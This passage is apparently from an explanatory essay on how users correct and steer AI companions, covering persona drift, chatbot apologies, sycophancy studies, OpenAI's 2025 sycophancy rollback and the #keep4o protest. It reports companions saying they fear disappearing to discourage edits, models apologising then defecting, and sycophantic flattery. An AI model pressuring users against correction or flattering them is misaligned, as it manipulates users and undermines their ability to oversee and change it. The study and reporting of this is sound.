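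Participants tried to recover their companions by repeating familiar phrases, and some looked for ways round the company's restrictions. Many moved their companion to another company's chatbot by copying over the memory documents and instructions. One woman said that hers "still says all the same things" on Grok, though "maybe a little less poetic". A man who moved his companion from ChatGPT had to accept that the companion would be a little different.

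Moving a companion to a new model keeps the text but changes the weights, so it can alter his values as well as his poetry. Participants found Claude nice but less spontaneous, and several disliked Grok's "frat-boy" manner. If a companion's description doesn't mention women because the old model needed no instructions about them, he might behave differently on the new one. Anyone who moves a companion would be wise to write down the limits the old model followed without instructions.

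### Unease about control

Many people who know how to steer a companion feel some unease about doing it. Lee and colleagues' survey respondents leaned against steering overall, and many wanted their companion's character to emerge and change over time. Two interviewees had asked their companions to choose their own names, out of respect for the companions' agency. The woman who kept the saved statement wouldn't use tricks to override the model's restrictions, which to her would be "like trying to hack it". She preferred to negotiate and to praise what she liked.

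A member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI had a similar worry about romance. The member loved the companion and knew she was "just" code, but didn't want to "force it". Among the 28 people who answered Lee and colleagues' questions about their companion's mind, more thought it could be wronged than thought it could wrong anyone. To someone who believes a companion can be wronged, rewriting its opinions overnight probably seems serious.

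Some people deal with the unease by consulting the companion. In Skjuve and colleagues' survey, 41% had involved the AI in customising it, and 55% had not. Many of those who did thought it would write better instructions. Others felt they owed it a say, including one who wrote, "This is a relationship, not a dictator ship." Another participant thought consulting an AI was a mistake because it "can't choose things, and it doesn't have opinions".

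Asking a companion about a proposed change can produce useful suggestions, but it is a poor way to obtain consent because a sycophantic model tends to approve whatever the user seems to want. One participant asked a chatbot whether it would like a name, and it told them to choose.

A companion can also argue against being changed. Some participants in Lee and colleagues' study had companions that asked them to create memory documents or said they were afraid of disappearing, and these moments often deepened the bond. This could make it very hard for users to edit a companion that treats them badly. The study does not show that the companions felt fear, and a model could be imitating the many frightened machines in fiction.

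A better reason for restraint is that people value a companion that can disagree with them. This reason holds whether or not the companion has a will. Some of Lee and colleagues' participants counted being "called out" by their companion as a milestone in the relationship. Someone who edits away every opinion she dislikes may end up with a companion whose approval means nothing to her. Amy can avoid this by changing only the few things she won't accept and leaving the rest, such as Alex's dislike of the skirt, as they are.

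But Alex wouldn't be any more independent if Amy never edited him. He would still follow a description that somebody wrote and run on a model that a company trained and can replace without asking her.

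## Checking whether the change worked

Suppose that Amy has objected to what Alex said about her skirt, he has said he is sorry, and she has also rewritten his description. Whether any of this worked is really four questions, and they can have different answers:

| Question | What Amy can look at | What can mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Did the companion apologise? | The apology | Very little, but the answer settles very little |
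| Does it behave differently now? | Its replies to a similar scene in the same chat | Her objection is still in the context |
| Does the change survive a new conversation? | Its replies in new chats, both early and late | A few lucky replies |
| Does the change reflect her considered values? | Her own judgement some days later, and what she wrote down beforehand | Relief, flattery or a persuasive explanation |

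The Minion study counted an apology as one sign that a conflict was resolved. An apology is by far the easiest of the four items in the table to get.

### What an apology is worth

A friend's apology is decent evidence that he will act differently, because he will remember it next week and would be embarrassed to repeat the offence. *Chatbot apologies* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that a chatbot's apology has only the linguistic form of one, because chatbots lack the capacities and moral standing that apologising requires. Even if this is wrong, Alex's apology may not carry over to the next chat.

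A model's conduct can also contradict its apology within a single interaction. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), models played strategic games in which they could apologise, pay compensation, and then cooperate or defect. Some apologised, paid and defected anyway. When GPT-5.5 and Gemini paid, both players often cooperated, but across all the models, neither payment nor friendly language was a reliable sign that the relationship had been repaired. The paper therefore measures the apology, the payment, the next action and the other player's response separately. Games are very different from romances, but they make the next action easy to see, which in Amy's case is what Alex says when she mentions that she is going out.

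### Why agreement is weak evidence

Amy might ask Alex directly whether he now thinks what she wears is her own decision. He will probably say yes, but the longer they have been together, the weaker that answer may be as evidence that he has changed.

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks and send an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, each ending with some version of "Was I wrong?" Reddit users had judged the person to be wrong in all ten. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile summarising the student.

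| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. Unrelated conversations containing nothing about the student still raised agreement by 5 to 15 points in three of the models. According to Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggested that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

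The researchers also had two of the models explain political topics and asked the students how closely each explanation matched their own views. Adding a student's conversations brought the explanations closer to the student's views only when the model could work out those views. In her objection, Amy tells the model exactly what she thinks about clothes, so it can then repeat her opinion back to her. From a single reply, she can't tell whether the model is doing this or Alex has changed.

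These were general-purpose models answering students, and companies have since replaced most of them. The researchers built their own memory profiles because they couldn't access the memory features of commercial chatbots. GPT 5.1 shows that a model doesn't have to become more agreeable as it learns about a user. But a companion has a long history with the user, a memory and an instruction to be close to them, so a yes from it is hard to rely on.

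Amy would learn more by mentioning in passing that she's wearing the skirt to dinner, without saying what she hopes to hear.

### Asking the companion whether it has changed

A companion's description of itself can stay the same while its behaviour changes. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) had five models play students with various levels of ADHD symptoms, such as distractibility. Every three rounds, the researchers took a copy of the conversation and had the model fill in a symptom questionnaire about itself. Three other models, which hadn't seen the persona, rated the student's recent behaviour.

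The self-reports stayed stable, but in free conversation the symptoms that the raters could see faded when the persona called for strong or moderate ones. *Stable Personas* (2026), an earlier study, suggests this is probably because a model answering questions about itself has the persona in its context, while the raters see only its behaviour. If Amy asks Alex what he thinks about her clothes, the model can take the answer from the description she wrote.

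Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues removed up to 97% of the drift by replacing the free conversation with scripted questions that kept returning to relevant situations, such as lectures and homework. This helps people who build simulated students, but it complicates testing a companion. A question about skirts probably makes the model more likely to apply the rule about skirts. If Amy tests Alex only with such questions, he may seem steadier than he would be over an evening of ordinary talk.

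### How corrections fade

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested how well reminders keep a model in character. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. Without reminders, most of the character had disappeared by the end of the conversation, with the average symptom score falling from 27.5 to 7.6 out of 54.

Repeating the whole persona slowed the later decline by 35–38%, and a general reminder to stay in character slowed it by 22–27%. The best method slowed it by 87%. It used a second model to compare the student's latest messages with its earlier behaviour and write an instruction about any lapses. Even with this method, the score fell from 26.6 to 18.9. The method also differed from the others in other ways, so the experiment can't show that the specific instruction made the difference. Still, the result gives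 Amy a reason to write "You're commenting on my clothes again, so drop it and ask about my evening" rather than "Remember who you are."

Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, the score barely moved over stretches with a reminder and fell by about five points over stretches without one. Part of that gap comes from a steep drop at the start, before any reminders. Amy's objection stays in the chat, so its effect should last longer than a reminder's. Still, a good reply right after a correction is only weak evidence that the twentieth reply will be good too.

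Drift can also make a correction look more effective than it was. *Persistent Personas?* followed eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the murderous computer HAL 9000, through conversations of more than 100 rounds. As the characters faded, the models refused more unsafe requests, as they would have without a persona. If Alex's prejudice comes from his description, it may likewise fade over a long chat, whatever Amy says. She would naturally credit her arguments, and then be surprised when the prejudice returned in a new chat, where the description has its full effect again.

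Some apps replace the older part of a very long chat with a summary. Amy shouldn't count that as a new conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined persona drift in 23 models over long coding sessions and found that condensing the context didn't reliably reset the drift, though restating the instruction helped.

### A small test with invented numbers

Amy can answer the second and third questions by counting objectionable replies. She chooses one scene, in which she tells Alex that she's going out with friends in the short skirt. Before collecting any replies, she decides that a reply is objectionable if he tells her to change clothes or makes his affection depend on what she wears. She collects 20 replies in each of four situations.

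In the old chat, she regenerates the reply from the same point each time, because if she left 20 answers in the chat, each would influence the next. For the other two situations, she opens a new chat for every reply and keeps memory off, so that one trial can't affect another. (If she normally leaves memory on, her correction may carry over better than this test suggests.)

The counts below are invented:

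| Situation | Objectionable replies | Rate | Plausible long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old chat, before the correction | 12 of 20 | 60% | 39–78% |
| Old chat, after the correction | 2 of 20 | 10% | 3–30% |
| New chat, original persona | 11 of 20 | 55% | 34–74% |
| New chat, edited persona | 5 of 20 | 25% | 11–47% |

The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a rate from a small count. With only 20 replies, the intervals are wide, so Amy can see little beyond big differences.

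The correction worked in the old chat. If it had made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 12 and 2 would come up only about twice in a thousand such tests. But the improvement mostly didn't carry over to new chats, where the rate was 55%. That is five points below the original rate, with a margin of error of about 31 points either way, so she has no sign of a lasting effect but can't rule one out. If she had stopped after the second row, she would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

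To judge the edited persona, she should compare the last two rows, since both use new chats and differ only in the description. The rate fell by 30 percentage points. If the edit did nothing, a gap at least this large in either direction would have a probability of about 10% under Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. The edit probably helped, and keeping it would be reasonable, but she would need more replies to be confident. If the true rates are 55% and 25%, about 40 replies in each situation would give her roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

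Even if Alex's rate of objectionable replies really fell to 25%, that might not be enough for her. If she mentions going out five times, there's still about a 76% chance that at least one reply will be objectionable.

Collecting more replies of the same kind won't fix two problems with this test. All 20 replies after the correction share one history, so they show how that quarrel turned out, not how well her way of objecting works in general. The new chats also test Alex only at the start of a conversation, so she should bring up the skirt again after an hour of talking about other things.

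### Perceived alignment and the VAPT study

Counting can't answer the fourth question, because Alex could follow Amy's rule every time even if the rule poorly described what she cares about. She also can't rely only on whether he seems to understand her, because *perceived alignment*, how far a user believes that an AI's values fit her own, can differ from how the AI behaves when tested.

The most detailed study of such beliefs is *AI and My Values*, in which Yun, Su and Wang introduce the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT). They recruited 20 people in their twenties with 15 cultural identities between them. For about a month, the participants chatted with Day, the chatbot from the study of hidden agendas, about everyday topics such as work, friends and games. They sent it an average of 159 messages each. The researchers then showed them a model's interpretation of their values.

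For comparison, each participant completed a survey with 57 items, three for each of 19 values that divide Schwartz's ten more finely. Each item describes what matters to some person, such as being wealthy or caring for nature, and the participant rates it from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

Some people give high ratings to nearly everything, so the researchers *centred* the scores. They averaged each participant's three ratings for a value, then subtracted that participant's average over all 57 items. Suppose two people both average 5 on tradition. If the first averages 4.5 over the whole survey, her centred score is +0.5. If the second averages 3.5, his is +1.5, because tradition stands out more among the things he cares about. Centred scores therefore show a person's priorities, but not whether one person cares more about everything than another does.

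The interviews examined three abilities, which the researchers call extracting, embodying and explaining values.

For extraction, a model mapped the topics in each participant's chats, 2,207 in all, and grouped them under headings such as work, people and leisure. Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that their map was accurate. Several also pointed out that it covered only what they had happened to mention, and one compared it to the moon, which shows us only one side.

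For embodiment, a model answered five questions as if it were the participant. One was about wealth and another about community versus individual freedom. The other three were questions that the participant would ask a potential friend, such as what love means to them. The model gave four answers to each question: one based on the participant's chats, one on their survey scores, one on random values and one on the opposite of their views. Participants rated how much each answer was like them, again from 1 to 6, without knowing what it was based on.

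The researchers converted the average ratings to percentages with a simple formula:

> alignment = (mean − 1) / 5

A mean of 1 becomes 0% and a mean of 6 becomes 100%.

| Basis of the answer | Wealth | Community or freedom | Personal questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 76% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| Survey | 77% | 70% | 72% | 73% |
| Random values | 51% | 47% | 54% | 51% |
| Opposite values | 37% | 42% | 25% | 35% |

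The top score of 77% corresponds to an average rating of about 4.9, just under "like me". It doesn't mean that the AI got 77% of a person's values right. The random answers are the better baseline. They scored 51% because a pleasant, general answer suits most people a little. Knowing the participant's chats therefore added 26 points.

The four-point difference between the chat-based and survey-based answers is only 0.2 on the original scale. With 20 people whose ratings varied by more than a point, that difference is too small to show that a month of chatting works better than a survey.

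The opposite answers scored well above zero partly because people can see merit in both sides. One participant gave 6 to his own persona and 6 to its opposite, and said the two didn't contradict each other. The ratings also mix up an answer's content with its wording. Some participants recognised their beliefs but would never have put them that way. The reverse can presumably happen too, so Alex could seem to share Amy's values because he has picked up her jokes.

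For explanation, a model filled in the 57-item survey for each participant, using only their chats, and gave its reasons. It matched the participant's rating exactly 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. This is a moderate result, since two random ratings would be within a point of each other 44% of the time. When participants compared the charts from the two surveys without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 thought their own survey described them better. Of the five who preferred the AI's chart, one realised she had misread some of the survey questions, and another said Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle.

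The AI tended to overestimate how much users valued self-direction and underestimate how much they valued tradition. The researchers suspect this comes from the training data. The AI also tended to give low ratings to values that users hadn't mentioned. One man had rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6, but the AI gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. When he read the AI's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer, saying, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

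These errors would affect users differently. A companion that assumes everyone values independence will suit Amy, at least when they talk about clothes, and she may conclude that it understands her. A user who cares most about her religious duties but mainly chats about films could get a companion that keeps encouraging her to put herself first. She would have to state her priorities, because the model is unlikely to infer them.

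By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, but only seven thought it can have them. Yun, Su and Wang treat such answers as evidence about perception, since a fluent explanation can persuade people whether or not it is accurate. They also warn that an AI could use what it knows about a person's values against them. The 13 had just spent two hours reading personal and often flattering accounts of themselves, so their answers partly reflect how convincing those accounts were.

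The study was small, its participants were young, and they had not chosen Day as a companion or tried to correct it. The study's design is still useful to Amy, who is a biased judge because she wants her edit to have worked. She could ask a friend to mix unlabeled replies from the old and new versions of Alex, then mark the objectionable ones herself before finding out which version wrote them.

### Second thoughts

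The moment after a quarrel is also a bad time to judge its outcome. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents BITE, a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation twice, once right after it and again when they open an email that seems related to it, such as a booking confirmation after a chat about travel.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart.

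| What people rated | Ratings that changed | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 |

When participants reconsidered the replies, they mostly judged them less favourably. They trusted the replies less, found them less clear and, in 15 cases, considered them more harmful. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and with five measures, one such result can easily occur by chance. Clarity ratings fell 29 times and never rose, but the change was not significant, so the test seems to have compared averages for each of the only eight participants. The pattern is suggestive, but it would be unwise to rely on the exact numbers.

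In interviews, participants described what had changed their minds about chatbot advice. One followed a chatbot's recipe, needed help from YouTube and was disappointed with the meal. Another confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, and one of them pointed out that it had been repealed. Being asked the same questions repeatedly made one participant notice how affirming the chatbot was, and she decided not to take its praise too seriously.

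About 69% of the recorded conversations concerned homework, where users eventually find out if an answer was wrong. Amy has no such check for a companion's remark about a skirt. She can wait two or three days, reread the exchange when she's no longer angry or relieved, and ask whether she would accept the same treatment from a person. She may find that Alex's worry never bothered her and only the order to change did. Or she may notice that the compromise she was pleased with on Friday involved asking for permission.

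A later judgement isn't necessarily better. Gebreegziabher and colleagues couldn't tell whether their participants had become more accurate, had changed their expectations or were showing hindsight bias. Amy's priorities may also have shifted, partly through talking to Alex, so she should write down what she wants from him, and why, before she starts arguing about it. If she later disagrees with her note, she can at least see that she has changed her mind and try to work out why.

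## Pressing the company to change a model or keep it

Suppose that Alex still tells Amy to change her skirt in a quarter of new chats, even with his new description. The cause is probably one that only the company can change. Amy has several ways to press it, or to get round it:

| Route | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a reply | Adds to the data the company may train on | Usually gives no reason, and leaves her own chat as it was |
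| Reporting the problem | Tells the company what went wrong and in what context | She may never get an answer |
| Complaining in public | Shows whether other people have the same problem | Dramatic screenshots get the most attention |
| Sharing advice | Helps other users straight away | The model stays the same |
| Signing a petition | Puts many names behind one demand | The company can ignore it |
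| Leaving | Costs the company a customer | Costs her the relationship, and doesn't tell the company why |

A report is more useful if the company can reproduce the problem from it. Amy could send the exact message, Alex's description and her count of objectionable replies. If the remark also appears when she uses no character description, she should say so, because that rules out the description she wrote as the cause.

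### What a rating does

Nine of the 20 people Fan and colleagues interviewed had given a discriminatory reply one star or pressed the dislike button, sometimes with detailed reasons. All nine saw the companion as a machine. One thought that users have limited control and have to work with the engineers. Another believed that if "good users" keep improving a companion, everyone who talks to it will benefit.

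The interviewee who wanted to work with the engineers thought that one low rating might do little but that many could reduce offensive replies. Another interviewee, who isn't listed among the nine, had complained many times and wanted to know whether developers would keep ignoring the problem.

A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down affects a model indirectly. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores a model's replies during training using several *reward signals*, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How much a thumbs-down matters depends on the weight the company gives to users' approval.

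A rating alone also doesn't show why the user gave it. If Amy presses thumbs-down when Alex objects to her skirt, she might be offended, bored or annoyed that he repeated himself. Someone who enjoys jealous boyfriends may press thumbs-up on the same line. Ratings should therefore work best for faults that nearly everyone dislikes and are much less suited to conflicts of values, where users want different things.

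### The update that testers liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

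An invented example shows how this can happen even if everybody rates honestly. A user asks whether she was right to shout at her sister. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, the totals are:

> candid reply: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w
>
> flattering reply: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

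With a weight of 30% on approval, the candid reply beats the flattering one by 0.71 to 0.62. If the company raises the weight to 50% and the ratings stay the same, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Training starts to favour flattery once the weight passes about 43%.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, judging by their ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used it. (Usage is an especially poor measure for companions, since time spent arguing with one looks much like time spent enjoying it.) Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users, which it later called "the wrong call". The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. The company changed the model's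 hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. People can enjoy each compliment and still not want a friend who flatters them, so a company that follows its users' approval can end up with a model that is worse by those users' own standards.

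The evidence for this is OpenAI's own account, which doesn't show how many of the people who approved of the update later objected to it. Some of the critics may never have liked it. OpenAI changed several things at once, so it says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

The reversal took only days, but it is weak evidence that complaining works, because OpenAI's published principles already discouraged sycophancy and the critics were asking for something it already wanted. Users had a harder time when they objected to a change the company had made on purpose.

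### Replika in 2023

Replika's developers removed erotic role-play in 2023. Many users experienced this as their companion's death, according to a case study by Ciriello and colleagues (2024) summarised in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). They felt grief and betrayal, and argued about whether the company or the user should control the relationship.

People's strong reactions make more sense given what Replika was to them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) describes a Harvard Business School study in which about 37% of Replika users called their companion a partner. Users also reported being more satisfied with it than with most of their human relationships, including close friendships.

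The same change coincided with a sharp fall in complaints about unwanted sexual advances. The company had taken away what some users saw as a harasser and others as a lover, so a simple vote on the change would have gone against one of these groups.

### GPT-4o, from replacement to retirement

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that the removal was immediate. He quotes release notes in which OpenAI said old GPT-4o conversations would open in GPT-5. One user wrote in a *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o* on OpenAI's forum that customer support had promised in writing in June that OpenAI would not remove any existing model.

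Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and many also protested in a question-and-answer session that OpenAI's staff held on Reddit. One student told the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

The protest worked quickly. On 8 August, Altman said Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. The model came back that weekend behind a setting for older models, according to Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls*. By 13 August it was in the menu for all paying users, and SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted Altman's promise: "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." Free users didn't get it back, and Plus cost $20 a month.

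In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model mid-chat when the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had selected, including GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) treats this switching as part of the same dispute. For users with companions, the switch could come when they most wanted the companion to sound like itself.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to adapt and preferred its warmth and conversational style. It added that newer models had more personality and let users adjust their warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

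This time OpenAI did retire GPT-4o. Business, enterprise and education customers could use it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and everyone else's old conversations moved to newer models.

Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the service that lets other programs use its models, but this was an imperfect substitute for companion users. On 17 February, OpenAI withdrew the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT. The most recent fixed version still available dated from November 2024. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-4o from the API on 14 January 2027.

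### Losing a companion and losing a choice

Lai studied the first protest using 1,482 English #keep4o posts from 6 to 14 August 2025, which came from only 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, about 13% described depending on it for practical things such as creative work, and about 6% expressed both. Most posts fitted none of the study's categories.

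Many users were attached to the model itself. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote of a companion. For someone who believes this, moving the companion's instructions and memories to another model would not bring him back, so protest is the obvious way to try.

Lai also asked what turned private grief into demands for rights. Lai used a computer to search the posts for phrases about (1) losing a choice, (2) rights and consent, and (3) grief, friendship or betrayal, then compared groups of posts using *risk ratios*. A risk ratio of 2 means that a kind of protest was twice as common in one group as in the other. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

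| Posts compared | Rights-based protest | Relational protest |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention of lost choice, against none | 27.7% and 14.9%; ratio 1.85 (1.28–2.68) | 19.3% and 13.4%; ratio 1.44 (0.91–2.28) |
| Explicit or coercive language about lost choice, against all other posts | 30.6% and 14.9%; ratio 2.05 (1.42–2.97) | 15.3% and 13.6%; ratio 1.12 (0.64–1.96) |

People who wrote about losing a choice were more likely to demand rights, but there was no clear link between writing about this loss and expressing grief. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," and called this a basic right. Such a user might have accepted GPT-5 more readily if OpenAI had left GPT-4o in the menu.

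The finding is less certain than the intervals suggest. Nearly all of the second row's effect comes from 31 posts with words such as "forced", of which 16 also demanded rights. In the 41 posts that described the lost choice more mildly, the rate was 14.6%, no higher than in the rest. The calculation also treats every post as independent, although the average account wrote about four. Complaining that somebody took away your choice is close to claiming a right to choose, so some of the link may come from how the two categories were defined. Lai presents the results as associations and doesn't claim that losing a choice caused the demands.

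### What the wider movement wanted

Wu's study, from August 2026, covers much more of the movement. It includes 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, published between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting reached its highest level around the retirement in February. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify by their main theme:

| Theme | Share of posts |
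|---|---|
| OpenAI's response and whether to trust it | 15.3% |
| Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
| Organising the campaign | 10.9% |
| User rights and the governance of AI | 9.7% |
| What made GPT-4o distinctive | 9.5% |
| Switching, filters and other interference with the model | 7.9% |
| How OpenAI handled the transition | 6.7% |
| Alternatives to GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| No clear theme | 22.8% |

Users made a specific demand in fewer than half of the posts. In 46% of those, they wanted OpenAI to explain itself, respond to users or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. In about 21% they wanted the company to stop interfering with the model's behaviour, and in 1% they asked for compensation.

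Among people who gave reasons for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship, the most common reason, while 29% appealed to users' rights and 28% said nothing else was an adequate replacement. So offering these people a warmer model would have met only some of their objections.

The exact percentages are provisional. Wu has so far checked only the classification of reasons, using 200 posts, and a human coder's agreement with the majority of five models ranged from moderate to good. Nobody has yet checked the themes or demands this way. The small share of posts about alternatives is also weak evidence of how many people switched, since someone who had happily moved to another chatbot had no reason to keep posting #keep4o.

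### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many protesters said that newer models were cold or had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this by comparing GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations, eight about mental health and six with an AI companion. Each had ten user messages, which stayed the same whatever the model replied. Each model went through each conversation five times, which produced 2,100 replies. A language model scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

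| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.115). The newer models were better at detecting that somebody was in danger and somewhat worse at holding back advice. In one conversation in which a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

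Keeman and Keeman conclude that the protesters misdiagnosed what had changed. The study is decent evidence against the claim that newer models stopped responding to people's feelings, but it doesn't answer the protesters' complaint.

The test used GPT-5-mini, but the paying users who were comparing models had moved from GPT-4o in ChatGPT to the full GPT-5. The test also ran the models through the API with a four-sentence instruction to be supportive and no persona, memory or shared history. A companion user who says her partner has gone cold is drawing on that history, because she is comparing him with how he was last week.

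The scoring may also have been too coarse. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which leaves little room to distinguish a good reply from a memorable one. No human rated the replies, though Keeman and Keeman say a comparison with human experts is under way. They also disclose that the first author's company makes the scoring system.

Empathy was only part of what people missed. Wu's posts also mention GPT-4o's naturalness, its way of responding and the history users had built with it. A test of empathy would not detect the loss of these, just as a test of kindness would not distinguish your best friend from an equally kind stranger. OpenAI acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's warmth, and tried to make later models warmer.

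Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was less consistent, so it occasionally produced brilliant replies that people remembered. This is possible, but they didn't ask any users. GPT-4o's scores for recognising a crisis varied significantly more than GPT-5-mini's, but the difference in variation was small for empathy, where o4-mini's scores varied more than either model's.

The crisis results also matter because a user whose companion fails to detect that she is in danger may like how calm and accepting it seems. She could then sincerely campaign to keep a model that is worse for her.

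### Whom the campaigners represent

The people posting under #keep4o were a small and unusually committed group, averaging nearly ten original posts per account in Wu's sample. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from 8 and 9 August 2025 and found attachment to the model in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Lai's English sample may therefore understate how much of the worldwide protest was about attachment, although Naito's sample is small and comes mostly from X.

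OpenAI's figure of 0.1% probably understates how many people wanted GPT-4o by the end. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that campaigners dispute the figure. They point out that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o and that ChatGPT kept moving paying users to GPT-5, so they had to switch back by hand. Both objections are fair, because the figure only measures how many people chose the model under those conditions. Even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people, since ChatGPT already had 500 million weekly users in April 2025.

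Far fewer people signed petitions. The largest petition had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026. Another, which asked OpenAI to release the model for non-commercial research, had 472.

Some people with a stake in the decision opposed keeping GPT-4o. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that the model manipulated users' emotions over long conversations. People who were harmed by a model, or who stopped using it because it frightened them, are unlikely to join a campaign to save it. The campaigners' accounts are therefore good evidence of what they themselves lost, but not of what other users want or whether the model was safe.

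### What the protest won

In August 2025 the protesters won paying users six more months with GPT-4o. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before its removal, but OpenAI gave 15 days. OpenAI also says that the protesters' feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to more ways to customise ChatGPT. The protesters thus influenced the product even for people who had never heard of the campaign. But users gained no control over what happened next, and OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 as well on 11 March 2026.

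The concession did not require OpenAI to consult anyone or to keep a model for a minimum period. After the sycophancy episode, the company had said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. A little over three months later, it removed GPT-4o without warning.

The campaign continued after the retirement, but its demands shrank. About thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 28 February, with hundreds of paper cranes. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version so that others could run it, or at least to promise not to delete them if it wasn't ready to decide. According to 量子位, OpenAI had not responded by October, and the model's return in August 2025 remained the movement's only victory.

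Anthropic had already made such a promise in November 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. Because this is a standing commitment, users don't have to campaign for preservation each time a model is retired. But it doesn't require Anthropic to keep old models available, so users can still lose access to a companion whose weights are preserved.

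## Deciding which values users may set

While #keep4o campaigners demanded a right to choose GPT-4o, families were suing OpenAI over harm they blamed on the same model. Even a company that listens carefully to its users has to decide which of their wishes to grant. Suppose three people each add a line to their companion's standing instructions:

- A transgender woman writes, "Stop insulting my identity."
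- A devout Catholic woman writes, "Share my religion's view of marriage."
- A man who has fallen out with most of his friends writes, "Always agree with me."

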